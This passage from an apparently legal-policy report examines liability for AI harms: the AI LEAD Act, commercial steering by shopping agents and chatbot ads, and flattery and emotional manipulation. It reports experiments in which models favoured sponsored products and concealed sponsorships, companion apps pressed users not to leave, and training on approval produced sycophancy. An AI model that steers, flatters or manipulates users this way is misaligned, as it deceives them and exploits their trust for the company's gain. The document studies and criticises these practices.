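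Another clause lets a court infer a defect without proof of a specific one, if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect. This would help a plaintiff if an AI agent emptied their bank account for no reason. It would help much less in a case like *Raine*, because suicide has many possible causes.

The U.S. Senate bill's provision on warnings presumes that a risk is not open and obvious to anyone under 18. It doesn't specify what evidence would overcome the presumption. The claimant must still prove that the developer knew of the risk, or should have foreseen it, when the product "left the developer's control". That wording, like the wording of the Raines' complaint, doesn't suit a chatbot that its developer still runs.

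Deployers would usually not be liable. A deployer is liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. A modification counts as substantial only if it changes the system's purpose, function, design or intended use and the developer neither authorised nor reasonably expected it. A travel firm that wrote harmful instructions for a licensed model might avoid liability, because developers expect customers to write their own instructions. But the firm could be liable in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach.

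The bill's definition of a deployer also includes anyone who uses an AI system for personal purposes. Read literally, it could make an ordinary user pay for a bankrupt developer's mistakes, which can't be what the bill's sponsors intend.

Developers and deployers couldn't use their terms and conditions to waive users' rights, rule out a forum or unreasonably limit liability, and any such terms would be unenforceable. OpenAI could keep its ban on asking about self-harm, because the ban isn't a waiver, but it couldn't use the ban as a general release from liability.

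The bill defines harm much more broadly than ordinary product liability does. Its definition includes financial and reputational injury, so overpaying for a hotel room could count if a defect, carelessness or a broken promise caused the loss. It also includes emotional distress and "distortion of a person's behavior" that would be "highly offensive to a reasonable person". A user might therefore have a claim for manipulation even without losing money or becoming ill. But the bill doesn't explain how a court should recognise distortion, given that advertising and good advice also change people's behaviour. It also leaves unclear whether emotional distress has to meet the "highly offensive" standard.

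Other parts of the bill are open to objection. Its definition of AI is broad enough to cover a spreadsheet that forecasts sales. It counts volunteers who write free software as developers and, unlike the European directive, doesn't exempt them. It would apply to harm that happened before it became law if the suit began afterwards, so developers could face new liability for past decisions. The sponsors also declare in the bill that it doesn't implicate "expressive speech", but courts would decide that for themselves.

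The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and it would let states keep stronger protections. A family in California could therefore still use the consumer-expectations test and make the company justify its design, as *Barker* allows.

The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. There has been no widely reported vote since, and like Warner's bill it will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it first. Legislators have meanwhile proposed other ways to impose liability. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have a bill on hacking by AI agents that would impose both criminal and civil liability, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable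 for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have also drafted a duty of care for AI companies that would override state AI laws.

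## How far does each model reach commercial steering?

Commercial steering means tilting an assistant's recommendations or purchases towards whatever pays the company more. The user usually ends up with something that works and may never learn that a cheaper or better option existed. Consumer Reports' *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents* gives the example of Bob, who asks his AI agent for the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. If some manufacturers pay the company behind the agent, the company could favour them in several ways:

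- Training: it could train the model on examples that praise those manufacturers' machines.
- Hidden instructions: it could tell the model to prefer them in the system prompt, which Bob never sees.
- Ranking: its search software could put their machines at the top of the list before the model reads it.
- Paid placement: it could sell them a guaranteed mention in the answer.
- Default partners: it could have the agent search only shops that pay commission.

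*LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes a more direct method, in which the company would intervene inside the model to make a brand more prominent in its answers. Advertisers would choose from a menu of intervention strengths and prices, and the design discourages interventions that make the answers much worse. A ban on undisclosed payments would cover this kind of steering, but a law against disloyal instructions would miss it because the interventions leave no trace in the agent's instructions.

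### What companies offer in 2026

In April 2025 Amazon introduced "Buy for Me", an agent that buys products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon made it part of Alexa for Shopping, which uses a person's shopping history, preferences and audio data to recommend and buy things. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives, or whether the recommendations put users' interests ahead of Amazon's profit margins and advertisers.

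Google announced its Universal Cart, a shopping hub for AI agents, in the same month. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) describes it as part of a wider move from answering questions to spending people's money. Owens and Law want the companies to owe users fiduciary duties. They also quote Walmart's chief executive boasting that shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who didn't. That isn't good evidence of steering, because people planning a big shop may be more likely to open the assistant.

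OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, to American adults on its free and cheapest paid tiers. By October the ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". The company labels ads, separates them from the answer, and keeps them away from topics such as health and politics. Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks.

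OpenAI selects ChatGPT's ads with software that runs separately from the system that writes the replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*. This blocks the simplest way for an advertiser's money to affect an answer. OpenAI still has a financial interest in what people discuss, since a conversation about kitchens is worth more to it than one about grief. The separation could also change. By the end of August the ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, which gives OpenAI a reason to look for more places to put them.

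### What the experiments found

*Ads that Talk Back*, an early study of chatbots that wove personalised ads into their answers, warned in 2024 that such ads could increase manipulation. Later experiments measured how readily models steer users for commercial ends and how well the steering works.

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the study of consumer advice that Cheong and colleagues cite, tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt encouraged each model to favour certain airlines but didn't order it to. The model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at little more than half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of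 those who seemed poor.

A model that steers users less often may still fail to mention the sponsorship when it does steer them. In a second test, the user asked to book a particular airline, and some models brought up a sponsored alternative. When Claude 4.5 Opus suggested one, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time.

Users can easily protect themselves, at least against the first kind of steering. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight test in *Just Ask for a Table*, using ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. But people have to suspect a problem before they think of asking, and an AI agent that makes the purchase itself may never show them a table.

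The trick has no obvious use when the sponsored product is itself dangerous. Maier and colleagues told the two OpenAI models to promote payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest, and then had a user describe money troubles. The models mentioned the lenders in all 200 trials. This shows what a deployer could get a model to do, but not what ChatGPT does now, because the models are old and the researchers wrote the instructions.

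Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested steering on 2,012 American e-book readers. Each participant chose a book from a catalogue of several thousand, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly made one book in five "sponsored", so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Afterwards they asked participants whether the system had promoted any books, and which ones. A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed nothing.

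| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

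Persuasion had a much larger effect than placement. The chatbots rarely invented facts. They praised the sponsored books, but adding caveats about the other books was the tactic most strongly associated with success. A law against false statements would not cover most of this steering, because each caveat could be true.

The labels didn't reduce persuasion by a statistically significant amount. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed which books had labels without realising that the chatbot's arguments were also part of the promotion.

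The experiment is weaker evidence that steering makes people worse off. The researchers offered participants $1 to give up the book they had chosen, and those persuaded by a chatbot kept their books about as often as everyone else. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points. The books were also free, and participants might be harder to persuade when spending their own money. But the result explains why a law that requires proof of loss would often fail. Someone steered towards a good book has lost very little, even though the company used their trust to sell it.

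Competition alone probably won't prevent commercial steering. Consumer Reports suggests that a company could attract customers by accepting a fiduciary's duties, but customers can't choose a company for its loyalty if they can't tell whether it is loyal. Independent tests, which Consumer Reports also proposes, would give them some evidence.

### Working out a $25 loss

*AI Agents and the Law* describes an AI agent that paid $450 for an item, although another seller charged $425, because its company had a deal with the more expensive seller. Suppose the deal pays the company $15 per sale.

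The agent stayed within the user's $500 limit, so she can't complain that it disobeyed her. But if the company owed her a duty of loyalty, it breached that duty by taking a commission she hadn't agreed to. On the reasoning in *Tarnowski*, she could claim the $15 commission and $25 in damages for overpaying. If both sellers had charged $425, she would have lost nothing but could still claim the commission.

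Taking away the company's commission would not fully repay the user. Riedl and Desai describe a human agent who receives $10,000 to buy 100 widgets, finds them for $9,000 and secretly keeps the difference. Making him return the $1,000 repays his client in full. In the $450 purchase, the company receives only $15 of the $25 overcharge and the seller keeps the rest, so the user also needs damages.

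The sums become serious when one company makes the same choice for millions of people. Over ten million such purchases, they would be:

10,000,000 × $25 = $250 million in overpayments

10,000,000 × $15 = $150 million in commission

The second figure is easier to prove because the company's accounts would record the commission. If the agent would have chosen the expensive seller in two million cases anyway, because it delivered sooner, the deal would have cost users $200 million, but the commission would still be $150 million. To establish the users' loss, lawyers would have to argue about which purchases to count.

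But returning the commission only puts the company back where it would have been if it had been honest. If it had a one-in-four chance of getting caught, it would expect to repay $37.5 million of the $150 million, so cheating would still be profitable. A duty of loyalty therefore needs damages or penalties on top of disgorgement to deter a company that can hide what it does.

### Why product liability rarely helps

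The buyer's product liability claim would fail. The item she bought works, and the agent worked as designed. The tests for a design defect concern whether a product is reasonably safe, and causing a buyer to overpay by $25 doesn't make the agent unsafe.

Her loss is also purely financial. Under the economic loss rule, a person who has lost only money usually can't recover it through negligence or product liability. For example, a buyer can sue in tort if a ladder collapses and breaks his leg, but if it is just too short for the job, his complaint is a matter for contract law. The US Supreme Court explained the reasons for the rule in *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a maritime case that many state courts have followed. Turbines on four oil tankers had broken down, damaging only themselves. The companies chartering the ships sued the manufacturer for repairs and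 lost income. The Court held that contract law governed these losses, because a buyer can negotiate a warranty or pay less for a product without one. It also feared that manufacturers would otherwise owe indefinite sums to everyone whose business had suffered.

The argument about bargaining works for companies that charter oil tankers, but not for a person using a shopping agent. She can't negotiate the terms of service, and she doesn't know that the $425 offer exists. Contract law may not help her, since Greenwood found that the terms of the leading assistants generally put the risk on users. Courts usually allow claims for breach of fiduciary duty despite the economic loss rule, because protecting someone's money is often the whole purpose of the duty. They often allow fraud claims too, but those generally require proof that the company deliberately deceived her.

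Product liability could matter if steering led to an injury. Suppose a company takes money to put a space heater at the top of its agent's list, even though the agent has read in reviews that it overheats, and the heater burns down the user's house. The manufacturer is the obvious defendant. But the user could also argue that the agent's ranking was defective because a safer design, the same ranking without the payment, was available at almost no cost. The company would answer that a recommendation is an idea, not a product, but this time the economic loss rule wouldn't protect it.

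The AI LEAD Act would also help the buyer recover the $25, because it counts "financial injury" as harm. She would have trouble showing that a biased ranking is "unreasonably dangerous", as the bill's strict liability route requires. She would do better to argue that the company designed the agent carelessly, or that it broke a specific promise to recommend products impartially. But because the Act compensates for harm, she would have no financial injury to claim if both sellers had charged $425, and the company could keep its $15.

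### Where loyalty runs into difficulty

Companies would probably respond to a duty of loyalty by asking for consent. A line in the terms of service such as "we may receive compensation from our partners" shouldn't count, because it omits which partners pay, how much, and how the payment affects the user. Real consent would require a notice such as "This seller pays us $15. Another has the same item for $425." Few people would then choose the $450 offer, which is a good sign that the notice includes what they need to know.

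A vaguer notice might satisfy a lenient judge but have as little effect as the labels did in the book experiment. Salvi and colleagues therefore suggest separating the recommendation system from commercial goals altogether. Warner's AI AGENT Act instead forbids an agent from benefiting at its user's expense, even if the user consents.

A ranking can also be biased without any disloyalty. An assistant may favour a famous brand because that brand appears more often in the web pages it was trained on. If the company earns nothing from this, the user can at most complain about a lack of care. Some apparent bias is also chance. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,536 responses to real shopping questions and found that the recommended products often changed when a request was repeated, so one strange recommendation is weak evidence of bias.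 It also found that ChatGPT expressed a personal preference in 79% of responses that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini. A stated preference isn't evidence of a commission, but users have more reason to expect loyalty when a company designs its assistant to say "I'd buy this one", as a friend might.

The harder case is a company that earns commission from an unintended bias. Suppose engineers train an agent to recommend products that people don't return, and it learns to favour one large shop. That shop pays the company commission, but the payments played no part in the training. The traditional rule is strict. Salmon had very likely acted in good faith, and the court still made him share the lease. By the same logic, the company would have to disclose the commission and get consent, even if it could prove that the commission had never influenced the ranking. This is severe,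 but it means a court doesn't have to work out why the model made each choice.

Default partners call for a different kind of disclosure. An AI agent that searches only 40 shops may give an honest answer about those 40, just as an insurance agent who represents one insurer can honestly recommend that insurer's best policy. But the user needs to know that the search is limited, as the insurance customer needs to know that the agent isn't an independent broker. A company that calls its AI agent a personal shopper but has it search only shops that pay the company should face a claim for disloyalty.

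When a company favours its own goods, there is no commission to take back. Amazon profits from the sale itself, and it would be difficult to separate the profit due to steering from the profit it would have made anyway. Amazon could also deny that it owes the customer loyalty, since even Owens and Law concede that it is hardly shocking for Walmart's assistant to work for Walmart. That defence is good for an assistant that answers questions about Amazon's own catalogue, but much weaker for "Buy for Me", which goes to other companies' sites and makes a purchase in the customer's name. A court could reasonably hold that Amazon owed the customer loyalty in that purchase but not when she was browsing Amazon's own catalogue.

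ChatGPT's labelled ads raise a question about data more than about steering. If the answers are independent of the ads, OpenAI hasn't biased its advice, but it still uses what people tell ChatGPT to choose the ads. Balkin would allow this, since he accepts targeted advertising. The Stanford proposal would require informed consent, and so would traditional agency law if it applied. OpenAI lets users turn off personalised ads, but an opt-out is weaker than consent because many people never look for the setting.

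### Disclosure rules and the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission could act against steering without first showing that a company is a fiduciary. The FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce, with a separate test for each. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

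Deception law fits hidden commissions well. As Wu and colleagues point out, the FTC already challenges rankings that look impartial but depend on undisclosed payments. In 2020, LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, agreed to pay $350,000 to settle FTC allegations that it sold better positions in rankings it presented as impartial. A shopping agent that sold places in its recommendations would be doing much the same thing. Companies that have promised independence are especially exposed. If OpenAI let advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers, for example, the FTC could cite OpenAI's own announcement against it.

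The $25 overcharge could also be unfair. The FTC treats a small loss to many people as a substantial injury, so $250 million spread over ten million purchases would probably qualify. The users couldn't have avoided it, because the agent never showed them the $425 offer. The company might argue that commissions pay for a free service that people value. The FTC could answer that labelled ads might pay for the same service without the overcharge. But if the two sellers charged the same price, there would be no injury and the FTC would have to rely on deception.

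Genasci Smith and colleagues based their own disclosure rule on the FTC's endorsement guidelines, which they think should in theory already apply to AI agents. But it isn't clear how regulators would enforce the guidelines when an agent buys something without showing the user any recommendation. The FTC's AI cases in 2024 were mostly about exaggerated advertising, such as DoNotPay's claims about its "AI lawyer". Its recent unfairness cases over manipulative website design and data collection are closer to steering.

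Companies also have a commercial reason to make disclosures as inconspicuous as the rules allow, for example by using small grey type, because a clear label may reduce users' trust. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic study of how AI platforms combine ads with subscriptions, cites an experiment in which labelling a product as an advertisement made people trust the AI less, even though they had asked about that product.

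The FTC also has trouble recovering the money. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the agency couldn't use its quickest route to court to recover consumers' losses or a company's profits. For a breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, it normally has to win an administrative case and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. By contrast, a fiduciary has to give up a secret commission even if it acted honestly.

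## How far does each model reach flattery and emotional manipulation?

A company that steers shoppers toward particular products usually earns a commission, which appears in its accounts. Flattery and emotional manipulation often leave no such record, because nobody pays the company directly when its chatbot begs a lonely user not to log off, tells a man he was right to shout at his sister, or quietly talks a voter out of a policy she supported.

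These examples have different causes. Retention tactics are messages that keep people talking when they want to stop. Sycophancy can emerge when a company trains a model on users' approval, even if nobody at the company wants it. Deliberate persuasion happens when a company gives a model the goal of changing what users think or do. The categories can overlap, because a model trained to hold people's attention may learn retention tactics that nobody wrote.

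*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, separates two kinds of harm. Manipulation always causes "process harm", because it undermines a person's ability to reason. It causes "outcome harm" only if it works and leaves the person worse off. Manipulation can breach a duty of loyalty through process harm alone, while product liability requires outcome harm.

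### Messages that keep people talking

The best evidence on retention tactics comes from companion apps, which offer simulated friends and partners. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) reports that there were 337 such apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022, and finds substantial manipulative design in five popular ones.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four rounds of messages with a chatbot and then said it was leaving, 200 times on each app. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used a manipulative tactic, from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used none.

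About a third of the manipulative replies in that count were mild ones like "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say out of politeness. But 13% described physical restraint, such as a character grabbing the user's arm.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and said goodbye. Those who got a plain goodbye stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, people stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity helped explain this effect, anger helped explain why people answered the cruder tactics, and enjoyment explained neither. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative goodbye, and in about three-quarters the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

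Some companions prompt users to keep talking even when they haven't said goodbye. Users in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reported that their companions ended every message with a question. When one man said that talking had made him feel better, his companion asked whether the feeling was "a soft warmth, or just relief" and offered to keep sweet-talking him.

A duty of loyalty is well suited to flattery and emotional manipulation when a company sells its chatbot as a caring companion. Marks's version of the duty forbids exploiting emotional reliance, which these companies profit from through advertisements, subscriptions and extras. Under this duty, a user wouldn't have to show that she had become ill.

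Her remedy would be tiny, though. Suppose an app earns 10 cents an hour from advertisements. The 82 extra seconds in the experiment would be worth less than a quarter of a cent. If the trick worked on ten million goodbyes a day, the company would earn about $8.3 million a year:

10,000,000 × 365 × (82 ÷ 3,600) hours × $0.10 = $8.3 million

This probably overstates the gain, since people may stop falling for a trick they have seen before. A company that relies on subscriptions might lose money, because De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to quit the app. Needy and coercive messages backfired most, so a company has more reason to keep subtle tactics than crude ones.

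The company's best defence is that some adults want a dramatic companion. A woman who chooses a jealous boyfriend character has little ground to complain when he acts jealous. On Character.ai, another user may have written the character, so the company can also deny having planned the guilt trip. These arguments support letting adults ask for such behaviour, but not making it the default. Loyalty is therefore the better model for retention tactics on companion apps. Loyalty gives much less reason to object when a general assistant provides a recipe and then offers to write a shopping list, because the offer may be useful and doesn't exploit anyone's attachment.

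Product liability has the opposite strengths. A safer design is easy to describe, since the chatbot could just say goodbye, and the plaintiff doesn't have to prove why the company chose a different design. But losing 82 seconds is not an injury, so the tactics matter to a product claim when they contribute to a much worse harm. The Raines, for example, allege that features of ChatGPT made their son dependent on it and contributed to his death.

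Even then, causation is difficult to prove, and a plaintiff would need evidence from her own conversations and life. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued more than twice as long on average. The message may have prolonged the conversation, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to exchange such messages. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed people twice, links sustained companionship with lower well-being through less contact with other people. Its surveys can't rule out that people who were already withdrawing from others turned to chatbots.

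### How approval can produce flattery

A model can become sycophantic without anyone planning it. After it has learned from a large amount of text, developers usually train it further using ratings of its replies by people or software. The ratings become a reward score, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If people like agreement slightly more than correction, the scores will reflect that preference and training can amplify it.

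In a standard version of this method, the effect at the end of training is:

new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(reward gap ÷ β)

The reward gap is how much higher flattering replies score than candid ones. β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose 10% of replies start out flattering, which is odds of 1 to 9, and users approve of flattering replies four percentage points more often, which makes the gap 0.04. With β at 0.02, the odds rise about 7.4 times and flattery grows to 45% of replies. If a second reward signal deducts 0.03 for flattery, the gap shrinks to 0.01 and the final share is about 15%.

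Training models on people's approval may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a formal demonstration that this training can amplify biases in people's preferences. It also cites conflicting evidence on whether models are sycophantic before the training begins.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a real case. On April 25, 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, much as the second signal does in the example.

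Some of OpenAI's expert testers had thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But a small trial suggested users liked it, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. It released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By that Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have "unintended side effects".

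That account would help a plaintiff prove carelessness, because OpenAI knew about the risk, didn't test for it, and had a safer version available. It is much weaker evidence of disloyalty, because it describes OpenAI misreading its users' approval rather than setting out to exploit them.

### What flattery does to users

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common flattery is and what effects it has. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was wrong. When readers had blamed the writer, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

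In one of three experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a candid one. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They rated its replies 9% higher in quality, according to an earlier version of the paper (2025). The experiment measured people's intentions right after one conversation, not whether they later apologised.

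*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found, more reassuringly, that discussing a decision with a chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. The researchers gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, which offered 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. The gap between people with opposite leanings was still 0.22 standard deviations smaller among those who had a chat than among those who didn't. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chats would widen the gap.

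The two results are compatible, because flattering advice can be worse than candid advice and still be better than none. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering model with a candid one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary, somewhat flattering model with no AI at all. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic, its moderating effect shrank until they could no longer distinguish it from having no chat. A design defect claim resembles the comparison Cheng and colleagues made, because it depends on whether the company could have sold a safer version. The tasks also matter, because people have less pride at stake when they share money with a stranger in an experiment than when they have quarrelled with a sister.

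The studies also give mixed evidence on whether the market rewards ever more flattery. In Cheng's experiments, people preferred the flattering model to the candid one, but Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants considered the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Tests of 102 other models showed no upward trend in sycophancy. Companies may already be supplying about as much flattery as users like.

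More recent measurements suggest that companies can reduce sycophancy. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked for advice about their own lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic then trained new models on invented relationship problems in which the user pushes back. In a stress test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. The models also differed in other ways, so Anthropic doesn't attribute the whole improvement to this training.

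*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models for a wider set of behaviours, including flattery, hooks that prolong conversations, and presenting the chatbot as a replacement for human relationships. Among models released in September 2026, Grok 4.7 broke the researchers' rules in 13.8% of checks, GPT-6 Astra in 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.6%. Grok 3, released 19 months earlier, broke them in 67.3%. The rate for Claude Opus models barely changed between the February and September releases, so Anthropic's progress on relationship advice didn't carry over to everything in this test.

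The researchers chose messages that older models had failed on, so these percentages aren't rates for everyday use. Huang and colleagues also treat a violation as a sign of risk, not proof of harm. Grok's improvement may be the most useful result for a court, because it shows that a safer design was feasible.

### Who is responsible for unintended flattery?

The ban on self-dealing fits sycophancy poorly. A company can refuse a commission and still give advice, but it can't avoid benefiting when satisfied users return. Users also return to an assistant that gives them candid, useful answers, so if profiting from their return were disloyal, every company with a good assistant would breach the duty. A court would have to decide whether the company had gained by exploiting its users or by serving them.

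Flattery that began as an accident can become disloyalty if the company knowingly keeps it. Suppose a company's own tests show that a candid model gives better relationship advice, but that people return to the flattering one 5% more often. If executives keep the flattering model for that reason, they have put the company's interests above the users'. A plaintiff would need internal documents to prove that this was their reason.

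When nobody chose to make an assistant flatter users, the fiduciary duties of care and disclosure are more useful than the duty of loyalty. A financial adviser who calls every client's plan brilliant breaches his duty of care, even if he is sincere and earns nothing extra. If he also leaves out bad news the client needs, he breaches his duty of disclosure. A company that presents its assistant as an adviser could owe similar duties. Erickson would go further and have every human-like assistant gently challenge users' harmful impulses, though some users would resent it.

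Someone who asks for encouragement before a job interview should get it, but users who say they like flattery haven't necessarily consented to it. In one of the experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that flattery affected people more when they considered the adviser objective. Those people thought they were getting an honest opinion, so they hadn't agreed to be flattered.

Under product liability, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove motive. They could argue that training on approval without testing for sycophancy caused a flaw in every copy of the model, and cite the version OpenAI restored as a safer design. But if a chatbot tells a user "you were right" and the user then refuses to apologise to a sister, that refusal isn't an injury. The company would also say that "you were right" is an opinion, and courts don't apply product liability to opinions. The claim becomes realistic when, for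 example, a chatbot praises a man with schizophrenia for stopping his medication and he ends up in hospital. Even then, he must show that he would have taken the medication if the chatbot hadn't praised him.

For severe injuries, negligence and product liability work better than a duty of loyalty because they don't require proof of self-interest. But neither model does much about ordinary flattery. The best argument against accepting this gap is the number of people affected. If an assistant makes a billion people slightly less willing to admit fault, the total damage could be large even though no individual can prove any. That is a good reason for regulators to require sycophancy tests before release, but individuals would still have little to sue over.

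### Deliberate persuasion

Akbulut and colleagues tested deliberate persuasion on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. One group talked to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics in pursuit of a hidden goal. Another talked to a model with the same hidden goal but instructed not to deceive. A third group read cards slanted towards one side.

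In the policy conversations, the model used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only the goal. On policy and investment, both versions changed more minds than the cards, and the instruction to manipulate usually made no significant difference. People who had talked to either version about investments were also more likely to stake a small bonus on their chosen strategy. On health, only the model told to manipulate reversed more people's preferences than the cards. The frequency of manipulative phrases is thus a poor measure of influence, and a law that banned a list of them would miss much of that influence.

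A company that gives its assistant a hidden goal is close to Balkin's con artist. Suppose a proposed law would raise an AI company's costs, and the company instructs its assistant to turn users against the law whenever they ask about it. A user who wanted a fair explanation has lost no money and suffered no injury, so product liability gives her no remedy. If the company owed her loyalty in answering, it has breached that duty. Disgorgement wouldn't help, because the company made no profit from her conversation, but a court could order the company to stop.

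The company would rely on the First Amendment. Courts protect political persuasion more strongly than almost any other speech, and a newspaper may campaign for its owner's views. A duty of loyalty could let the assistant campaign too, provided the company told users which side it was on. But the Supreme Court has refused to treat professional speech as a separate category, so it is doubtful that a court could require that disclosure. Loyalty is still the better model for hidden persuasion, but it is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge when the subject is a user's health or savings than when it is politics.

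Product liability becomes useful if persuasion leads to physical harm. One of the invented supplements in the experiment brought on sleep quickly but could leave people groggy in the morning. If a real assistant had a hidden goal of promoting such a pill, and a user who took it fell asleep at the wheel, the user could argue that the goal was a design defect because the same assistant without it would have been safer.

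### What counts as "distortion"?

The U.S. Senate's AI LEAD Act counts "distortion of a person's behavior" as harm only if it would be "highly offensive to a reasonable person", so the clause may cover only extreme cases.

The Restatement (Second) of Torts uses the same words, "highly offensive," in its rule on intrusion into someone's private affairs. Under that rule, a creditor who telephones two or three times isn't liable, but one who hounds a debtor with constant calls may be. If courts borrowed this approach, a single guilt trip by a chatbot probably wouldn't qualify, but pleading with a widow every night for months might. That standard is high, but lower than the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires "outrageous" conduct.

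The greater difficulty is that the bill, read literally, applies the offensiveness test to the distorted behaviour rather than to the method that caused it. A man who won't apologise to his sister is behaving badly, but in an ordinary way. A voter who changes her mind about a policy hasn't done anything offensive, although she might be furious to learn how it happened. Congress could fix this by asking whether the method of influence would be highly offensive.

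One advantage of the test in flattery cases is that it depends on what a reasonable person would think, so a company couldn't defeat a claim just by showing that the user enjoyed the conversation. The bill would also allow injunctions, which could make a company redesign its chatbot.

### Laws that ban manipulation directly

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits some manipulation whether or not the company is a fiduciary or its system is a product. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists four conditions that must all be met for the main ban to apply. Someone must put an AI system on the market or use it. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Those techniques must aim to materially distort people's behaviour or have that effect. They must also cause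 significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate. The ban should therefore help against tactics a model learned by itself, but a company could argue that accidental flattery isn't a "purposefully manipulative" technique.

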